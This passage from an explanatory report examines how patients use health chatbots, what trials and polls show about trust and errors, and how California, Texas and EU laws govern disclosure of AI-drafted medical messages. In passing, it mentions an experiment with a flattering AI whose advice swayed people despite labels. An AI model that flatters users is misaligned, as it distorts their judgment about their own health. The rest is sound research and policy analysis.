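This pattern could arise whatever people's attitude to machines, because a person who cannot tell gallstones from indigestion will drop right suggestions and keep wrong ones whoever makes them. The trial also did not compare chatbot advice with human advice, so it cannot test for automation bias in the strict sense. A few participants revealed how they decided. Two seemed to treat the chatbot as a person, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident", which recalls the persuasive LLM explanations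 in the skin experiments. Another appeared to withhold a symptom to see whether the chatbot's diagnosis would account for it.

Bean and colleagues do not report which course of action the chatbot recommended in each conversation. A participant who wrongly stayed at home may have ignored good advice or followed bad advice, so it is unknown which error was more common when participants chose what to do.

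The scenarios were also artificial, because participants had to report symptoms they had read about rather than felt. But real patients are often frightened or in pain, and they may not know which symptoms matter either.

### Chatbots that ask the questions

The greater medical knowledge of newer models would do little by itself to help people name their condition, because the models in the Oxford trial could themselves already name it in 95% of cases. According to The Star, Bean said that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do, instead of leaving users to write the perfect message.

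A Google study supports this. For *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) recruited 13,917 people through the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026 and had them describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four asked for more information, using either the standard questions that doctors learn or questions of their own choosing, before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

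Doctors then checked the chatbot's list for 517 participants who had also received a diagnosis from a clinician. The right diagnosis was in the top five in 77.5% of cases for the versions that used standard questions and 72.1% for those that chose their own, but the difference was not significant. On average, the four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead the conversation.

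The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations but could not ask questions themselves. The study used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was an old model by the time the study ended, so the improvement came from the instructions rather than from a more capable LLM.

Interviewing users addresses the loss that occurs when they leave out facts. It may do nothing about the larger loss, which occurs when users draw conclusions from the chatbot's answer. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what people concluded from it, and a user who sees the right diagnosis third in a list of five still has to choose it.

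Other recent tests also lack human participants. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way researchers pose a case affects how often a health chatbot seems to misjudge its urgency, but its experiments included no people and so cannot show what a person would do with the answer. Results from the Oxford trial suggest caution about testing without people. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with an LLM playing the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and it did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

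Asking users whether a chatbot helped them is not a good way to find out whether it did. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, compared a plain chatbot with one that followed a structured plan to prepare people for a medical appointment. Across 866 conversations with 802 American adults, both the users and the clinicians who reviewed the conversations preferred the structured version. But the users' ratings did not correlate significantly with the clinicians', so a high rating from a user did not reliably predict a high rating from a clinician.

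### How many people use chatbots for health

In a May 2026 poll of 2,480 American adults, the health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. Other polls give similar figures. About a quarter of adults told Gallup in late 2025 that they had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, according to AP's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026).

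Few people treat a chatbot as their main source of health information. In a 2026 YouGov survey, 8% said they turned to AI first with a health question, compared with 24% for search engines and 22% for health professionals. Most of the AI users Gallup surveyed wanted quick answers or extra information, and many used AI to prepare for an appointment or make sense of one afterwards. About three in ten said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and roughly two in ten had felt ignored or dismissed by a clinician.

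People use AI for health information even when they doubt it. TechTarget's *42% of patients using AI for health don't follow up* reports that 67% of adults in an earlier KFF poll were not convinced that AI gives reliable health information. Participants in Würzburg similarly rated AI advice lower but showed as much interest in the AI service. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center report based on 3,488 adults, found that almost all of those who used chatbots for health considered the information helpful. Given the result from Tan and colleagues, this is weak evidence that the information was good.

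In KFF's (2026) poll, 29% of adults said they had used AI for advice about their physical health in the past year, and 16% for their mental health. According to TechTarget, 42% of those who used it for physical health, or about 12% of all adults, did not follow up with a professional, nor did 58% of those who used it for mental health.

The poll's count of people who did not follow up with a doctor does not show how many relied on a chatbot too much. Some may have stayed at home with a serious illness because a chatbot had reassured them. But the count also includes anyone who had no reason to make an appointment because they learned that their cold needed only rest, and anyone who ignored a chatbot's advice to see a doctor.

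In an October 2026 survey reported in Independent en Español's *¿Qué le preguntan los estadounidenses a la IA sobre su salud?*, 63% of people who used AI for health said they had at some point followed its advice without first checking with a professional. About half said they had acted on information before realising that it did not fully apply to them. MD Live, which sells online medical appointments, commissioned the survey and has an interest in such findings. Half of the sample were millennial parents, so the figures may not represent users in general.

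People seem to want more supervision of medical AI than they seek out. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, describes a poll in which 56% of Americans were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment if a doctor could overrule it, but only 9% wanted AI to make those decisions without a doctor's review. Respondents may have had serious decisions in mind, whereas much of what people ask a chatbot at home is minor.

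### Why frequent users report more trust

Most people who use AI for health information say they trust it, and few non-users do, according to KFF. In its May poll, 69% of monthly users were confident they could tell true health information from false when it came from AI, compared with 51% of those who used it occasionally or never. The Oxford participants were poor at picking out the right suggestions, which gives some reason to doubt that confidence, though they tended to be surer of their choice of action when it was right.

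Several explanations would produce the same gap:

- People who already trust AI are more likely to start using it.
- Using a chatbot may build trust, because most of its answers are sensible and users rarely discover which ones were wrong. Many minor illnesses clear up whatever the advice.
- People who have a bad experience may stop. If 100 people try a chatbot and the 40 who dislike it give up, the remaining 60 will report more trust than the others even if using it changed nobody's mind.
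- Something else may encourage both. KFF found more confidence among younger adults and graduates, and NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care, who also have more reason to ask a chatbot.

A poll measures use and trust at the same time, so it cannot show which came first or whether a third factor explains both. Pollsters can adjust only for factors they asked about, such as age and education, and they might miss a general readiness to trust. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, people with more experience of generative AI considered every source more competent, even the human nurse, so this readiness may explain part of the link between use and trust.

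To tell whether using chatbots increases trust or trust leads people to use them, researchers need to follow the same people over time or assign chatbot use at random. The Oxford trial assigned it at random. Afterwards, participants who had used GPT-4o were significantly more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had been worse at naming the patient's condition. Because of the random assignment, this difference can't be explained by people choosing the chatbot because they already trusted it. The effect did not appear with Llama 3 or Command R+, and one session with invented symptoms is weak evidence of what months of regular use would do.

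## California's disclosure law and the effect of telling patients about AI

People who type their symptoms into a chatbot know that a machine is answering, but patients reading a portal message usually can't tell whether AI wrote it. Duke's respondents seemed to assume that a person had written any message without a label. Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 law has required health care providers to tell patients about some AI-written messages. But it exempts any message that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed, including the kind of AI drafts that Duke, Stanford and Groningen studied.

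### What AB 3030 requires

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices, including group practices, to give a notice when they use generative AI to produce a written or spoken message about a patient's "clinical information", meaning information about the patient's health. Messages about appointments, bills and other clerical matters need no notice. The law also doesn't cover a general chatbot that someone consults at home, because the company behind it is not one of the listed providers.

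The notice has two parts. One tells the patient that generative AI produced the message, and the other explains how to contact a human provider, an employee or another appropriate person. Providers can choose their own wording, but the law fixes where the statement about AI must appear:

| Type of message | Position of the statement |
|---|---|
| Letter, email or other occasional message | Prominently at the beginning |
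| Online chat | On display throughout |
| Audio | Spoken at the start and the end |
| Video | On display throughout |

AB 3030 requires neither part if a "human licensed or certified health care provider" has read and reviewed the message. The law does not define "reviewed", set a minimum time for the review or require a record of it. The reviewer does not have to be the patient's own doctor, or a doctor at all, because the definition of a provider covers anyone licensed or certified under California's rules for the health professions.

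The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) describes how legislators narrowed the bill while it was pending, for instance by limiting the notice to messages about clinical information. The state's two medical boards handle violations by physicians, while licensed facilities and clinics remain subject to their existing enforcement rules.

### One reply with and without review

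Suppose a man writes to his clinic in Sacramento that his calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight. An LLM drafts a reply telling him to rest, raise the leg and call if it is no better in a week. The draft does not address a possible blood clot, the same error as in one of the faulty drafts in Biro's simulation.

If the clinic's software sends this reply automatically, AB 3030 applies because the message concerns the man's health. The reply must begin with a prominent statement that generative AI produced it and must tell him how to reach a person. The advice is still dangerous, but the disclosure gives him a reason to question it and a person to ask.

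If a nurse reads and reviews the draft, misses the problem and sends it unchanged, the clinic does not have to give notice. The man receives the same dangerous advice with no sign that a machine wrote it. If the nurse sent the draft without reading it, the exemption would not apply, but the man would have no way of knowing that, and a regulator might struggle to prove it.

The exemption therefore treats a clinician's review as a substitute for warning the patient. That seems optimistic, since most of the physicians in Biro's study missed each serious error. Still, the exemption has a sensible purpose. A clinic that wants to avoid the notice must have someone qualified read the message, and a reviewed message is probably safer than an unreviewed one. Patients might also stop paying attention to the notice if it appeared on every message that AI had helped write.

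Patients who learn to expect a notice on AI messages may take its absence as proof that a person wrote the text, even though in California a person may only have read it.

California would not require the AI label used in the Duke survey, which described a message that software had helped create and a doctor had checked. Where AB 3030 does require a notice, the wording that Duke's respondents liked best, which credits Dr. T with writing the message, would probably not satisfy the law because it doesn't tell patients that AI generated the text.

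### A stricter California law from 2027

California's AB 1979 will restrict what AI can do without a clinician, whether or not patients are told that AI is involved. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), providers may not use AI to perform clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals. They must also take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care.

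An automatic reply that assesses a swollen calf could break this rule even if it begins with the required notice. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that the law still allows automated communications that involve no professional judgment, such as reminders and updates to health records. AB 3030's notice may therefore matter mostly for fairly simple health messages, because riskier ones will need a clinician and can then go out without a notice.

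The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) quotes Assembly member Bonta, who wrote AB 1979, as saying that having a human in the loop is "not a panacea". Bonta drew this conclusion from a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when a systematically biased AI advised them.

Another bill, AB 2575, would have stopped developers and deployers of clinical AI from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the AI was the legal cause of harm. Newsom vetoed it, objecting to other parts of the bill.

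AB 3030 covers messages that AI generates, so it does not apply when a California doctor asks an AI for a diagnosis and then explains it in their own words. The Medical Board notes that the state's Medical Practice Act does not require doctors to tell patients about AI in their practice.

### Texas and the European Union

TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules* describes Texas's two disclosure laws as in effect. Senate Bill 1188, which took effect in September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records that AI creates. Unlike in California, practitioners must disclose their use of AI even if they review its work.

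The other law, House Bill 149, took effect in January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) requires a provider who uses AI "in relation to health care service or treatment" to disclose it by the date the service begins, except in an emergency. The disclosure must be clear and in plain language, but it can be a link to a separate web page. Providers have 60 days to correct a violation after the attorney general notifies them. Penalties for violations that cannot be corrected range from $80,000 to $200,000.

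It is uncertain whether House Bill 149 covers a draft that a clinician edits and sends. The phrase "in relation to" is broad, and the law has no exemption for reviewed text. However, the law requires telling patients that they are interacting with an AI system, which does not describe reading a doctor's message well. *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* (Pierce, 2025), an article for the Texas Medical Association, describes the duty as applying when the patient interacts with AI.

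In the European Union, the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that people must learn they are dealing with an AI at the start of the first interaction, unless this is obvious. The rule covers AI that communicates directly with a person in a two-way exchange, but not AI that works through a human intermediary. A doctor who checks and sends an AI draft seems to be such an intermediary.

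| | Patient chats directly with a provider's AI about their health | Clinician reviews an AI draft and sends it |
|---|---|---|
| California | Notice throughout the chat | No notice |
| Texas | Notice by the start of care | Uncertain under House Bill 149; notice if AI was used for diagnosis |
| EU | Notice at the start, unless obvious | No notice under the rule on direct interaction |

Texas's law may cover more of what doctors do with AI, but its notice can come long before the message it concerns. A patient might follow a link to the notice at a first appointment in January and receive an AI-drafted reply in June. California's notice appears on the message itself, where the reader could use it.

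The EU also has a stricter definition of human review than California, though for a different purpose. AI-written text that informs the public about matters such as public health needs a label unless someone has reviewed it or taken editorial control. The European Commission defines review as someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examining the substance, and excludes superficial checks such as spelling corrections. That test does not apply to private messages between doctors and patients, but it would suit AB 3030's exemption.

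Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* reports that the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

### The ethical dispute over disclosure

The main argument for telling patients is autonomy, a person's right to make informed decisions about their own care. Cavalier et al. cite Laacke et al., Nannini et al., and Jedličková as holding that respect for autonomy requires full disclosure, even if it makes patients less satisfied. The Duke researchers agree that patients have a right to know where their information comes from. They add that clinicians already have more power than their patients, and that hiding the use of AI would make this imbalance worse.

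The bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby supports transparency in principle but doubts that it works in practice. As Cavalier and colleagues summarise the argument, a bare notice will mean little to patients, while a full explanation of the technical details, risks and benefits might overwhelm people who trust their clinician to make the right decision.

The two sides may be assuming different purposes for the notice. If it is meant to help patients decide what to do, Blumenthal-Barby's objection is strong. The man with the swollen calf learns that AI wrote his reply, but not how often such replies are wrong or what this one might have missed. California's contact instructions partly address the objection, because they give him a way to follow up on his doubts.

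If the purpose is to avoid deceiving patients, a bare notice may be enough. A doctor's name under an AI draft encourages patients to believe the doctor wrote it, and the notice corrects that belief even if they do nothing differently.

Clinicians have long sent standard paragraphs, or text that a colleague prepared, without saying so, which suggests that authorship alone does not always call for a notice. But authorship matters more in some messages than in others. A patient who reads that a lung mass is probably harmless may be relying partly on the belief that the doctor considered the scan and chose those words.

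Cavalier and colleagues also consider letting each patient choose whether to learn about AI use, which they call ethically reasonable but hard to put into practice. Blumenthal-Barby's objection would still partly apply, since patients would need some understanding of what the information means before they could sensibly decline it.

### How a doctor's use of AI affects trust

Disclosure reduced satisfaction only slightly in the Duke survey, but its effect on trust in the doctor may be much larger. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, Chen and Cui (2025) asked 1,762 Americans in June 2024 to imagine having moderate symptoms and considering a visit to "Doctor M", who had average experience and expertise. Some participants read nothing about AI. Others read that Doctor M used AI such as ChatGPT not at all, moderately or extensively when evaluating symptoms and choosing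 treatments.

Participants then rated how likely they were to seek the doctor's help. The researchers converted the five possible answers to a scale from 0 to 1, so each step is worth 0.25.

| Description of Doctor M | Average intention to seek help |
|---|---|
| Does not use AI | 0.63 |
| No mention of AI | 0.50 |
| Uses AI moderately | 0.34 |
| Uses AI extensively | 0.30 |

Trust in Doctor M, as a person and as a professional, was also highest when the doctor did not use AI. The effect was similar across age, gender, education and political party, but smaller among people who often used AI themselves.

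The published effect sizes compare the two groups whose doctor used AI with the two whose doctor did not, so they combine the penalty for using AI with the reward for rejecting it. Compared with no mention of AI, either level of use lowered intention by about 0.18 on average, or roughly 0.7 of a step on the original five-point scale. In the Duke survey, an AI label lowered satisfaction by only 0.09 of a step compared with no label.

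Several differences between the studies probably explain the gap. Duke's respondents read a sensible message, whereas Chen and Cui's knew almost nothing about Doctor M except how much the doctor used AI. Using ChatGPT to choose a treatment is also more serious than using it to draft a message, and in 2024 it may have made the doctor seem careless. The small difference between moderate and extensive use suggests that people reacted mainly to whether the doctor used AI at all.

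If patients prefer a doctor who rejects AI to one who does not mention it, some practices will have a reason to advertise that they don't use AI, and others will have a reason not to disclose that they do.

It is hard to say whether participants trusted Doctor M too little, because the experiment gave no information about whether AI made the doctor's diagnoses better or worse. Physicians in Everett's trial did better with AI, while those in the first Lahore trial did worse when its advice was flawed than when it was sound. A patient who knows only that a doctor uses ChatGPT cannot tell which situation applies.

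People may still give weight to a medical AI's conclusions. In an experiment described in Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (2026), participants consulted "Dr. Alex", and an AI chatbot either supported or disputed the doctor's recommendation. Agreement raised participants' confidence in the recommendation, while disagreement made the medical question seem more uncertain and the doctor seem lazier.

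Disagreement between the doctor and the AI increased uncertainty most among people who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans. That looks more like deference to AI than aversion to it. It need not contradict Chen and Cui's result, because a patient may dislike a doctor who relies on AI and still worry when an AI's opinion contradicts the doctor's. AI was also the doctor's tool in one experiment and a separate opinion in the other.

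Dr. Alex was itself an AI simulation, which limits what the experiment can show about human doctors. More than half of the participants found Dr. Alex human-like, and the chatbot's opinion affected confidence only among them. Cheng Chen, the study's first author, warns that online patients may mistake AI for a human doctor, or a human doctor for AI. Such mistakes are a good argument for notices in online consultations.

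The researchers' advice on handling disagreement is harder to reconcile with disclosure. Chen suggests that a doctor could say one of their tools had highlighted some points worth exploring. This might protect trust, but it avoids mentioning AI, as does the phrase "automated tools" in Duke's more popular wordings. Sundar, another of the researchers, recommends explaining why the AI's conclusion might differ, for instance because its data came mostly from people unlike the patient. That gives the patient a reason to accept or discount the conclusion.

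### Whether a notice helps patients catch errors

The European Commission expects notices to help people "calibrate their trust" in what an AI tells them. For that to happen, a notice must reduce belief in wrong messages more than belief in right ones. An experiment could measure this as:

(fall in acceptance of wrong messages) − (fall in acceptance of right messages)

A result of zero would mean the notice lowers trust in everything equally. A positive result would mean it makes readers more discerning, and a negative result would mean it mostly puts them off good advice.

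A notice that lowers trust in all messages equally could still prevent some harm, but when most messages are sound, most of the ones patients doubt will be safe. In the earlier rough calculation, about four dangerous replies remained among 200 drafts that clinicians had used. If a notice made patients doubt one reply in ten regardless of content, they would doubt about 20 safe replies and, on average, 0.4 dangerous ones. That is 49 safe replies doubted for each dangerous one, and the ratio gets worse as the AI improves.

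The trade might still be worthwhile if patients who doubted a reply simply phoned the clinic, because a missed blood clot can kill. This is a good reason for California to require contact instructions. But 20 extra calls for every 200 messages would use up some of the time that AI drafts are supposed to save, and patients who ignored good advice without calling could be harmed.

The Duke survey cannot show which of these effects a notice has, because all its messages were sound. The MIT label experiment included inaccurate answers, but the AI label seemed to reduce trust mainly in the accurate ones, which is the opposite of the desired effect. The sample was too small to be sure. In the experiments with X-rays and with a flattering AI, labels lowered some ratings but did little to reduce the advice's influence.

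These results suggest that a general notice is more likely to lower people's opinion of AI text than to help them find its mistakes. The evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments tested whether a notice like California's, with instructions for reaching a person, leads patients to question errors in messages about their own health.

A notice specific to each message might work better. The Penn State participants changed their confidence when an AI disagreed with a specific recommendation, and the physicians in the second Lahore trial did better with cues that included a confidence signal for each case. Such a signal helps only if it is usually right, since the Penn State result implies that a mistaken AI objection could also make patients doubt a good doctor.

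Patients can also check some facts without medical training, such as which medicines they take, which symptoms they reported and when those symptoms began. A notice could ask them to check these facts in the reply, which is more useful than telling them only that AI was involved. A patient given such a notice might have caught the misspelled medicine in one of Biro's drafts. It would not have helped the parent of a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, because noticing that error requires knowing what the symptoms mean.
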